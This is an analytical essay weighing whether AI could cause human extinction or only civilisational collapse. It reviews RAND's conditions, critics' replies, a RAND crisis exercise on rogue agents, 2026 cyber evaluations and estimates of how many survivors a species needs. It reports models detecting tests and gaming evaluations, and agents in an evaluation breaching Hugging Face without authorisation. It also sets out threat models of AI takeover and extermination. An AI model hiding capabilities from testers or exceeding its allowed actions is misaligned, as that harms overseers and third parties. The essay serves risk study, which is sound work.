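The evidence on concealment is also limited. The International AI Safety Report is a review by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to a press release on its second edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that some models find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release. The panel judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

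Behaving well in a test is much easier than hiding a worldwide industrial project from inspectors, customs officers and suppliers. But the finding also makes the other conditions harder to assess, because a model that recognises tests could conceal a dangerous objective or skill from its testers.

### Operation without human maintainers

An AI system that met every condition except the fourth could cause civilisation to collapse, but it would probably stop working too. As people died, the power stations and data centres would shut down, and nobody would be left to repair them. The RAND report predicts this outcome for the infrastructure AI depends on today. Some people would therefore probably survive the collapse.

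Geoengineering may be an exception. Once enough of the gases were in the atmosphere, the warming would continue even if the AI system stopped running. RAND bases the fourth condition on the AI system's need to take further action against survivors, which applies much better to nuclear war and pandemics than to an uninhabitable planet.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone that closely matches this condition. In a January 2026 forum post, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their equipment. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers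 into chips and build new power plants.

Cotra argues that AI systems would need to reach this point before killing the last humans, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". This gives an AI system a reason to wait if its goals require it to keep running, but doesn't physically stop one without that need. Cotra's milestone is also more demanding than RAND's condition, because an AI system would have to keep running only until it had killed the survivors. It might last a few years on stored chips and spare parts without being able to make new ones.

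Forecasts of AI self-sufficiency differ by decades. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says she thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long written about robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty years. He also thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

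Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is cognitive, in which case better AI could make existing bodies far more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can control their force precisely, and human bodies can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He expects that once somebody builds a robot as capable as a person, producing a hundred million or more that are cheap and easy to repair will take another ten to twenty years.

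They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks, it could take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks they might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but says it could take decades.

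Both expect AI to need fewer and fewer people well before it needs none. Cotra guesses, and Lee agrees, that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system could rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, even with much better robots, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world and each site, such as a mine in Chile, would need someone there.

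An AI system that depended on a few thousand captive workers could kill nearly everyone else without causing extinction, since the workers would still be alive. To kill them too, it would have to either replace them or not care what happened afterwards. RAND's fourth condition clearly doesn't hold today, but nobody has a reliable estimate of when it will.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

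In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects mainly that RAND looked at the wrong step. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to end resistance, which usually takes far fewer deaths. In the Observatory's example, the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI system might need even less force if it could also spread persuasive stories or hire people.

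The Observatory argues that an AI system could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan" once it was in control. A defender of this view adds in the comments on the post that it could order one part of the population to kill another, as human regimes have done in many genocides, often with simple technology. The AI system would also not need to hurry, because it might have billions of years.

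If an AI system took over, several of RAND's obstacles would weaken. The system would control the government, so it would no longer need to hide from the authorities. Communities could not easily isolate themselves from a government that knew where they were. The system could meet the fourth condition by keeping its human maintainers until it had built enough robots to replace them. The finding that one nuclear war would leave survivors would hardly matter.

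Rotterdam is a better analogy for gaining control than for keeping it. The Dutch surrendered to a human army that was already in the country, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI system that needed decades to replace its human workers would have to hold power throughout, so the claim that it would have billions of years assumes its control would be permanent. It would also have to want everyone dead, or at least have no objection, and the Observatory itself says extinction would follow "if desired".

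A critic in the comments replies that RAND deliberately asked a narrower question, about which techniques could kill everyone, and that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost". The critic adds that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools and that the Observatory should have named a strategy RAND missed.

The critic is right about the scope of the study. RAND examined direct extermination that begins while people are still in charge, whereas the Observatory describes a route in which AI takes over first. Both could be correct, since direct extermination might be extremely difficult while a takeover followed by extermination might be considerably easier.

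But in his Scientific American article, Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, on the grounds that people value its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That advice depends on the total risk of extinction, including any risk from a takeover. Because the study's scope is limited, the Observatory's objection doesn't undermine its findings about the three hazards, but it does apply to the policy advice.

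The Observatory also objects that nothing would confine an advanced AI system to the three hazards, and that predicting the plans of something far more intelligent than oneself is unreliable. These objections show that RAND hasn't proved its hypothesis. To refute it, the Observatory would need a convincing scenario, and its takeover scenario is convincing only to people who already think that AI could gain lasting control. The Observatory admits that all of this is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle it.

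### Is an explicit objective necessary?

Vermeer writes that none of the RAND scenarios could happen by accident. This is mainly because someone or something would have to keep overcoming obstacles and pursuing survivors long after an ordinary disaster would have ended. If an AI system had all the necessary abilities but no objective to cause extinction, the outcome would depend on its other goals. It might do no harm, but if those goals gave it a reason to take power, people would probably lose control of their future, though they might well survive.

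Sienicki and Sienicki explain why an AI system doesn't need to hate people to endanger them. Extra resources, continued operation and freedom to act are useful for many different goals, so an AI system might pursue them at people's expense while trying to do something else. They stress that this is only a possibility, and that not every capable system must seek power or resist shutdown. They also insist that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. An objective to kill everyone supplies much of that explanation, because it gives the AI system a reason to work against all three. An argument that doesn't assume such an objective has to explain their failure some other way.

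The objective could come from a person. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, extinction would be implausible unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and the actor need not be an AI system. Somebody who wanted humanity to die out could give an AI system that task, which would meet the first condition.

An attack meant to kill only some people may also end up killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intended to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In its scenario for states, governments program automated forces to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response triggers another, and the machines keep fighting as people die. In its scenario for institutions, a robotics company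 at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, hoping to bargain for its own safety with a vaccine that only it has, but the negotiations fail. Both scenarios count as intentional because someone meant to kill people, even though no one set out to exterminate humanity.

These scenarios don't refute RAND's claim, because some people survive in both, even though most or almost all humans die. The survivors are the people RAND says a deliberate exterminator would have to hunt down. Critch and Tsimerman show how a limited intention could lead to near-extinction, but they don't explain what would happen to the last isolated communities.

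Their scenario without intent to kill comes closer to a real exception. An economy run by machines for machines gradually takes over the farmland and pollutes the environment, and people starve. If it kept growing until the whole planet was uninhabitable, it would reach isolated communities without anyone looking for them. Extinction as a side effect of AI industry requires AI systems that can run that industry without people.

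According to RAND's report, enough geoengineering to threaten extinction couldn't be unintentional, because whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers. This is persuasive as long as the observers could stop the project. After a takeover they couldn't, so an AI system that changed the atmosphere for its own industrial reasons would have no need to hide it, and could threaten extinction without intending to.

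An explicit objective therefore seems necessary for the nuclear and pandemic scenarios, in which survivors have to be found and killed, but not for every route to extinction. It is even less necessary for serious damage. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants advising the American president learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, militaries and society "without known motives". They had to decide what to do without knowing whether the agents had an objective.

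## Routes that can cause collapse with fewer conditions

A collapse leaves survivors by definition, so an AI-related disaster can cause one even if it doesn't reach isolated communities and no AI system is still running afterwards. The disaster doesn't require an AI system with its own goals either, because people can intend the harm, and in some cases nobody intends any.

A collapse also doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI system dominate the world. The major advantage that Sotala describes, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe, might be sufficient. If a system with only a major advantage turned on its developers, it might be trying to gain enough freedom of action to stop more powerful AI systems from taking over, rather than to take over itself.

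But a major advantage may not be enough to cause collapse. The 1918 influenza pandemic passed Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, and civilisation survived. A catastrophe becomes a collapse only if people fail to restore what it destroyed. Sotala touches on this when he warns that one disaster can leave institutions less able to handle the next.

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

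Her illustration of the accumulative hypothesis is set in 2040 and begins with separate harms, none of which threatens civilisation by itself. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

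These harms also make it harder to respond to an emergency. Citizens who can't tell real announcements from fake ones are less likely to follow official advice, and rival blocs are less likely to help each other.

Links between systems then make the harms worse. Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military. When governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Errors can also spread when one AI system builds on another's flawed output.

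In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. Financial markets crash and people riot. Efforts to restore order fail because nobody trusts anybody, while AI systems in healthcare and communications malfunction as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

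The argument for the final step, irreversible collapse, is thin. Kasirzadeh compares society to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and says that recovery would be extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility. Her scenario explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild. That would require a further condition, such as a ruined environment. Without such a condition, the scenario still ends in collapse, but society might recover.

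The decisive hypothesis requires a single superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of society. Each resource the system acquires makes it better at acquiring the next and harder to stop. The accumulative hypothesis requires far less of the AI. It needs only several ordinary systems, each affecting some part of society, and it allows for partial recoveries along the way. However, it requires more to go wrong among people and institutions, so although it sets fewer conditions for the AI, it does not necessarily set fewer overall.

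The decisive hypothesis would become more credible if a single AI system could acquire money, computing power and access faster than people could take them back, especially if each gain made the next one easier. It would become less credible if highly capable systems continued to need human help or if people could reliably shut them down.

The best evidence for the accumulative hypothesis would be that societies were taking longer to recover from shocks of a similar size, or that failures in one sector were increasingly causing failures in others, with AI contributing to the change. A growing number of AI incidents wouldn't be enough, because people might fully repair the damage from each one. A large cyberattack on power grids could occur under either hypothesis, so one would have to know whether a less weakened society would have withstood it.

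To the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and shows where to look for early warnings. She acknowledges that the monitoring needs a lot of development and that researchers should test the hypothesis with computer simulations. Her reply is a good reason to do the monitoring, but until somebody specifies which measurements would count against the hypothesis, its supporters can interpret almost any quiet period as one in which risks are building up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for either hypothesis and says only that she sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative one less plausible.

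### Misuse

Collapse through misuse needs only four conditions: somebody wants to cause damage on a huge scale, AI gives them the means, defences fail to stop them, and society can't repair the damage before it loses the institutions and technology it depends on. The AI system doesn't have to act on its own or survive the disaster.

The means may be getting easier to obtain, at least for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models now trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore need to wait only about half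 a year for an equally capable open one. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed models' capabilities.

Doing damage on a global scale is much harder than obtaining a capable model. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke think it unlikely that terrorists could scale up attacks with swarms of armed drones enough to cause a global catastrophe, or prepare such attacks unnoticed. They are less sure that this applies to drones that deliver other weapons of mass destruction. They define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, which is far less than collapse would probably require.

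Even a successful attack would probably not cause extinction, because the attackers might die in the chaos or lose the electricity and networks that their AI tools need. It could still cause extinction if they had released something that kept spreading by itself.

### War accelerated by AI

Much of the public debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Maas and colleagues doubt that these weapons could cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near term. They discuss Anthony Aguirre's estimate that small armed drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them hit their targets and delivery doubles the cost, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Estimates of the cost of a single North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, so the drones wouldn't be dramatically more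 or less cost-effective than the weapons that states already have.

The chapter's main reason for doubt is that too few drones might be made. It cites a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. The forecast is weak evidence today because it predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine. The chapter also acknowledges that attacks on a globally catastrophic scale might become possible if the whole commercial drone industry, which sold around five million drones in 2020, switched to making weapons.

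Maas and colleagues are more worried about the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. The destructive power already exists. By one estimate, the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries, and planners at the time didn't know that soot from burning cities might cool the climate and cause famine. AI could make nuclear war more likely through technical faults, operator mistakes or changes in how secure each side believes its forces are.

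In this route, AI only has to tip an existing confrontation between nuclear-armed states into large-scale war. Civilisation then collapses if nobody stops the escalation in time and the survivors, including those in countries that stayed out of the war, can't repair the damage. The AI doesn't need any aims, since it could be a warning system that makes an error. Nuclear war would most likely stop short of extinction because, as RAND argued, even all the world's warheads couldn't reach everyone. Nobody would be looking for the remaining people once the weapons had run out or the chain of command had broken down.

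### Failure of shared infrastructure

Civilisation could also collapse because too many essential services depended on the same AI systems. A minimal set of conditions for this route is that services in many regions share a system or supplier, a fault or an attack disables those services together, and neither backups nor manual operation can keep people supplied until the services are working again. A fault could cause this without anyone intending harm.

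Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when important institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, they may become more likely to fail together. Physical infrastructure has similar weak points. Maas and colleagues warn that even a temporary disruption to internet connection points, narrow shipping canals or the regions that grow much of the world's food could have regional or global effects. However, they say it is unclear whether an attack on such places could kill a million people.

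People who can feed themselves without the grid, the internet or international trade would have the best chance of surviving such a failure. The failure would also disable any AI system that needed the same electricity. Something else would have to kill the survivors for this route to end in extinction.

In all three routes, a disaster becomes a collapse only if people can't repair the damage. The accumulative hypothesis is mostly about this condition. A society that has already lost trust, reserves and skilled workers is less able to recover from an attack, a war or a blackout. The gradual harms Kasirzadeh describes could therefore make each route more dangerous without being a separate route.

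### RAND's crisis exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the RAND exercise mentioned above, in which AI agents take control of robots and infrastructure. In the two-hour role-playing game, participants acted as senior officials advising the American president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future and assumed that technology and politics would be much the same as today.

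In the first of two turns, a massive cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country, and similar attacks are reported worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

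RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations.

The participants' recommendations depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could make the crisis much worse and might even turn an infrastructure failure into a war.

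Participants also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would also have needed help from the companies that made and ran the equipment, some of them foreign. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since the attacker might have compromised any switch that relied on software. An emergency shutdown could save the power grid from an attacker and still leave people without power, and participants worried about the economic and social effects of turning so much off.

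Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so widely. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and healthcare, and a plan prepared in advance. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but didn't know which would work. The two groups that discussed the public's role couldn't agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, because the country might need some of them to recover.

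The exercise provides some evidence that the American government would struggle to intervene in such a crisis. RAND wrote the attack and the spread of the agents into the scenario, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely the crisis is. It also ended before showing whether society would recover. The 26 deaths and widespread disruption in the scenario are very far from collapse.

### Cyber evidence from 2026

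AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. AISI tests this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

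AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. This second result is more relevant to the infrastructure route, because such systems run power stations and waterworks. But both ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

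AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released since then have substantially exceeded both trends. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more.

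Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the capabilities of Mythos. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional, but it also means that more than one company could build such a model.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a harder range without human help. The range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.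 According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that the range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

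Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

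AI systems have also carried out attacks outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists this breach, with a link to OpenAI's account, among several recent incidents in which AI systems carried out unauthorised cyber activity although their instructions were only to complete an evaluation. In some of these incidents, the systems attacked real organisations through software those organisations relied on. AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

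The Hugging Face breach is evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised damage while doing an assigned task, without anyone telling them to attack a real company. This supports the claim that an AI system doesn't need a long-term goal of its own to be dangerous. It isn't evidence that the agents could have brought down a power grid, let alone many at once.

The AISI tests show that AI can break into some networks, which is only part of what an attacker would need to cause a collapse. The attacker would also have to disable essential services across much of the world and keep them disabled, despite the efforts of the people who run them, until institutions fell apart. Neither the tests nor the Hugging Face breach came close to showing that AI can do this. Engadget also mentions, without giving details, that an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's welfare department offline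 for days. Even if that is accurate, a functioning state can repair the loss of some services at one department.

### Whether societies would absorb the shocks

A sceptic can argue that societies usually recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse. The sceptic can add that defenders would adapt and that AI will help them too, for example by finding weaknesses before attackers do. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer says the tools that can protect Britain from AI-powered attacks already exist, but organisations now need to use them more urgently. His advice includes keeping tested backups and being able to isolate and restore compromised systems while critical services continue.

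Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly affect everyone. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but civilisation survived it, which supports the sceptic's view.

Past recoveries from isolated failures are weak evidence that we could recover from correlated ones. Suppose ten power grids each have a 1% chance of a long failure in any given year. If they fail independently, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will fail that year but practically no chance that all ten will, so engineers and equipment can come from the grids that still work. If all ten run on the same AI system and can fail only through a flaw in it, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together,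 leaving no working grid to send help.

The second arrangement would look safer most of the time. It would have no failures in 99% of years, and an 82% chance of going two decades without one. People could easily take that record as proof that the shared system was reliable, and close their backup plants or stop training staff to run the grid by hand.

Correlated failures aren't necessarily permanent, though. If one flaw has disabled every grid, one correction may restart them all, whereas separate faults would each need their own repair. Engineers would need their own working power and communications to deliver that correction, which is why participants in RAND's exercise asked for separate backups and secure channels to be set up before any crisis.

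## Whether a collapse would end in extinction

Even if nobody managed to restart the grids, a collapse would leave survivors. Humanity would die out only if something later killed them all or if they had too few children who survived to become parents. One self-sustaining community anywhere on Earth would prevent extinction.

### How few people are too few

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of the about 8 billion people alive would leave 800,000 survivors. One that killed 99.999% would leave 80,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000.

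The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 EA Forum post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, puts it at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. The podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives the figure as a single group of around 300. A catastrophe would leave fewer than 1,000 people only if fewer than one person in eight million survived.

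A group below the minimum viable population wouldn't necessarily die out. Rodriguez cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but the population grew rapidly. Still, those 350 people had trade and neighbours, which the survivors of a global collapse might not have.

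Where the survivors are also matters. If 800,000 people lived in 80,000 bands of ten, every band would be below the minimum and would probably have to join others to last. Rodriguez estimates that a band of ten would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and that a group of 100 would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. This assumes that the groups are evenly spread, are looking for each other and have no seas or mountains in the way. Fear of infection might keep them apart, though she doubts that thousands of groups would avoid each other for a generation.

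Once groups are large enough to sustain themselves, being scattered protects the species. If n groups each have a probability q of dying out, independently of one another, the chance that they all die out is qⁿ. Rodriguez applies this to the 800,000. If they form 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they form 80 groups of 10,000 with the same odds, it is 45%. She considers 99% too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 and would go no higher than 90%, at which the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

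These calculations depend heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. If there were, say, a 5% chance of something that would kill all the groups at once, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. A disease that reached every group might do that, but a drought or a contaminated well wouldn't.

### Rodriguez's three cases

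Rodriguez asks whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as a period of more than six months in which nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government, produce little or nothing. She considers three catastrophes of increasing severity.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a direct result |
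|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe temporary cooling | "very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, worse temporary cooling | "fairly unlikely" |

(One sentence about the last case has "fairly likely", but her summary and her conclusion both have the opposite, and a commenter pointed out the apparent slip.)

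Much of her argument rests on what she calls the grace period, when survivors can live on supplies left from before the collapse while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. The fewer survivors there are, the longer the supplies last. Billions of people would use them up within several months to a year. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so the limit would be how long food and medicine keep, which she guesses is well over a decade.

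Modern people might be hopeless at living off the land. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Rodriguez also checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several doomed expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of it.

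A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in much of the world, but some agriculture would probably survive in places such as New Zealand and Australia. People on coasts could also fish. Models of a war between the United States and Russia predict cooling of 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. The cooling would last between one and ten years.

Some readers think she is too gloomy about the milder cases. In the first case, she expects that if civilisation did collapse, fighting over supplies would reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, which is still far from extinction. One commenter strongly disagrees, because half as many people need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms and power stations running. Another replies that workers might not turn up to run them during such a deadly pandemic.

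Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. That is well above the minimum needed for genetic diversity, because small populations can also die out from starvation or bad luck. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had succeeded, its members would have had enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, but on Rodriguez's estimate they would probably have died out anyway.

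Rodriguez describes her whole analysis as a first step. She spent about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other and another on natural shocks. There is little other work to check it against, and Wiblin and Harris remark that very few people have spent serious time on the question. ÓhÉigeartaigh covers the factors behind recovery or extinction after a collapse in one sentence, which refers readers to Maher and Baum, MacAskill and Belfield. He concludes, broadly in line with Rodriguez, that extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination.

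### Prevention, response and resilience

Surviving a collapse is the last of three defences in a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A given risk leads to extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability is

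p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started, and e is the probability of extinction, given a global catastrophe. With invented values of 20%, 25% and 1%, p is 0.05%.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing how many times the same money could halve each one. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% because there is hardly any time to respond after the impact, so deflecting asteroids and storing food would make more sense than trying to reduce g. The researchers admit they haven't modelled how the defences affect each other. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

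The value of e depends on how a catastrophe could reach the last people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways to kill everyone directly:

- It is everywhere people could live, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere.
- People carry it with them, like a disease with a long incubation period. It would still have to get to submarine crews, shelters and isolated peoples.
- Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. They call this agency risk, and the someone may be a machine.

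A catastrophe would be extremely unlikely to reach everyone by chance. But it could still cause extinction indirectly, by making the environment unable to support people or by permanently destroying an ability that society needs to survive.

They also argue that a catastrophe that kills 99.9999% of people presumably has some way of reaching practically everyone. The 8,000 survivors may therefore still be in danger from whatever killed the others, so it isn't enough to ask how well they would farm.

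Rodriguez in effect estimates e for disasters in which no agent is trying to kill people, so the estimate doesn't apply to every AI risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' AI example is a system that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives, which they class as an agency risk.

### Slower routes to extinction

Rodriguez's post sets aside extinction that comes later, after a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she discusses the possibility that survivors never regain modern technology and an asteroid or supervolcano eventually kills them. She isn't very worried about this. She guesses that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most, because people would know that advanced technology was possible and would have old machines to take apart.

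ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction of 1 in 870,000 a year, which implies a chance of at most about 0.2% over two thousand years. At that rate, people would have to be stuck for roughly 100,000 years before the risk passed 10%. The limit reflects a past spent almost entirely without industry, so it may fit the survivors of a collapse better than people today, unless the catastrophe had also ruined the climate or the soil.

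The population could recover within centuries. According to figures in Wiblin and Harris' interview, a population growing at 2.2% a year, the record rate of the 1960s, increases about tenfold every 100 years. At the pace of early farming societies, the same increase takes about 240 years. Growing from 800,000 people back to 8 billion takes four tenfold increases, or about 400 to 1,000 years.

The recovery of technology is harder to predict. People could still examine Roman concrete buildings, but Rodriguez says that the first modern use of concrete came only around 1800. She also says that some Polynesian islanders lost the ability to build boats and that a group of Tasmanians apparently lost the ability to make fire. Skills can decay in a small population because too few learners become as good as the best teacher. The two-thousand-year estimate is therefore much less certain than the population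 calculations, although a delay of several thousand more years would add little to the risk of extinction from natural causes.

A second disaster could also strike before people had recovered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted flights to this one, and the congestion kept the planes from using their usual separate routes.

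ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to deflect an asteroid. Large asteroids are so rare that this combination is very unlikely. A second disaster is more worrying if the first makes it more likely, or if both have the same cause. For example, a war might follow the blackout, or the software that brought down the grids might still be running. Rodriguez thinks a single shock could more plausibly threaten everyone if the survivors were all in one small area, such as part of Australia.

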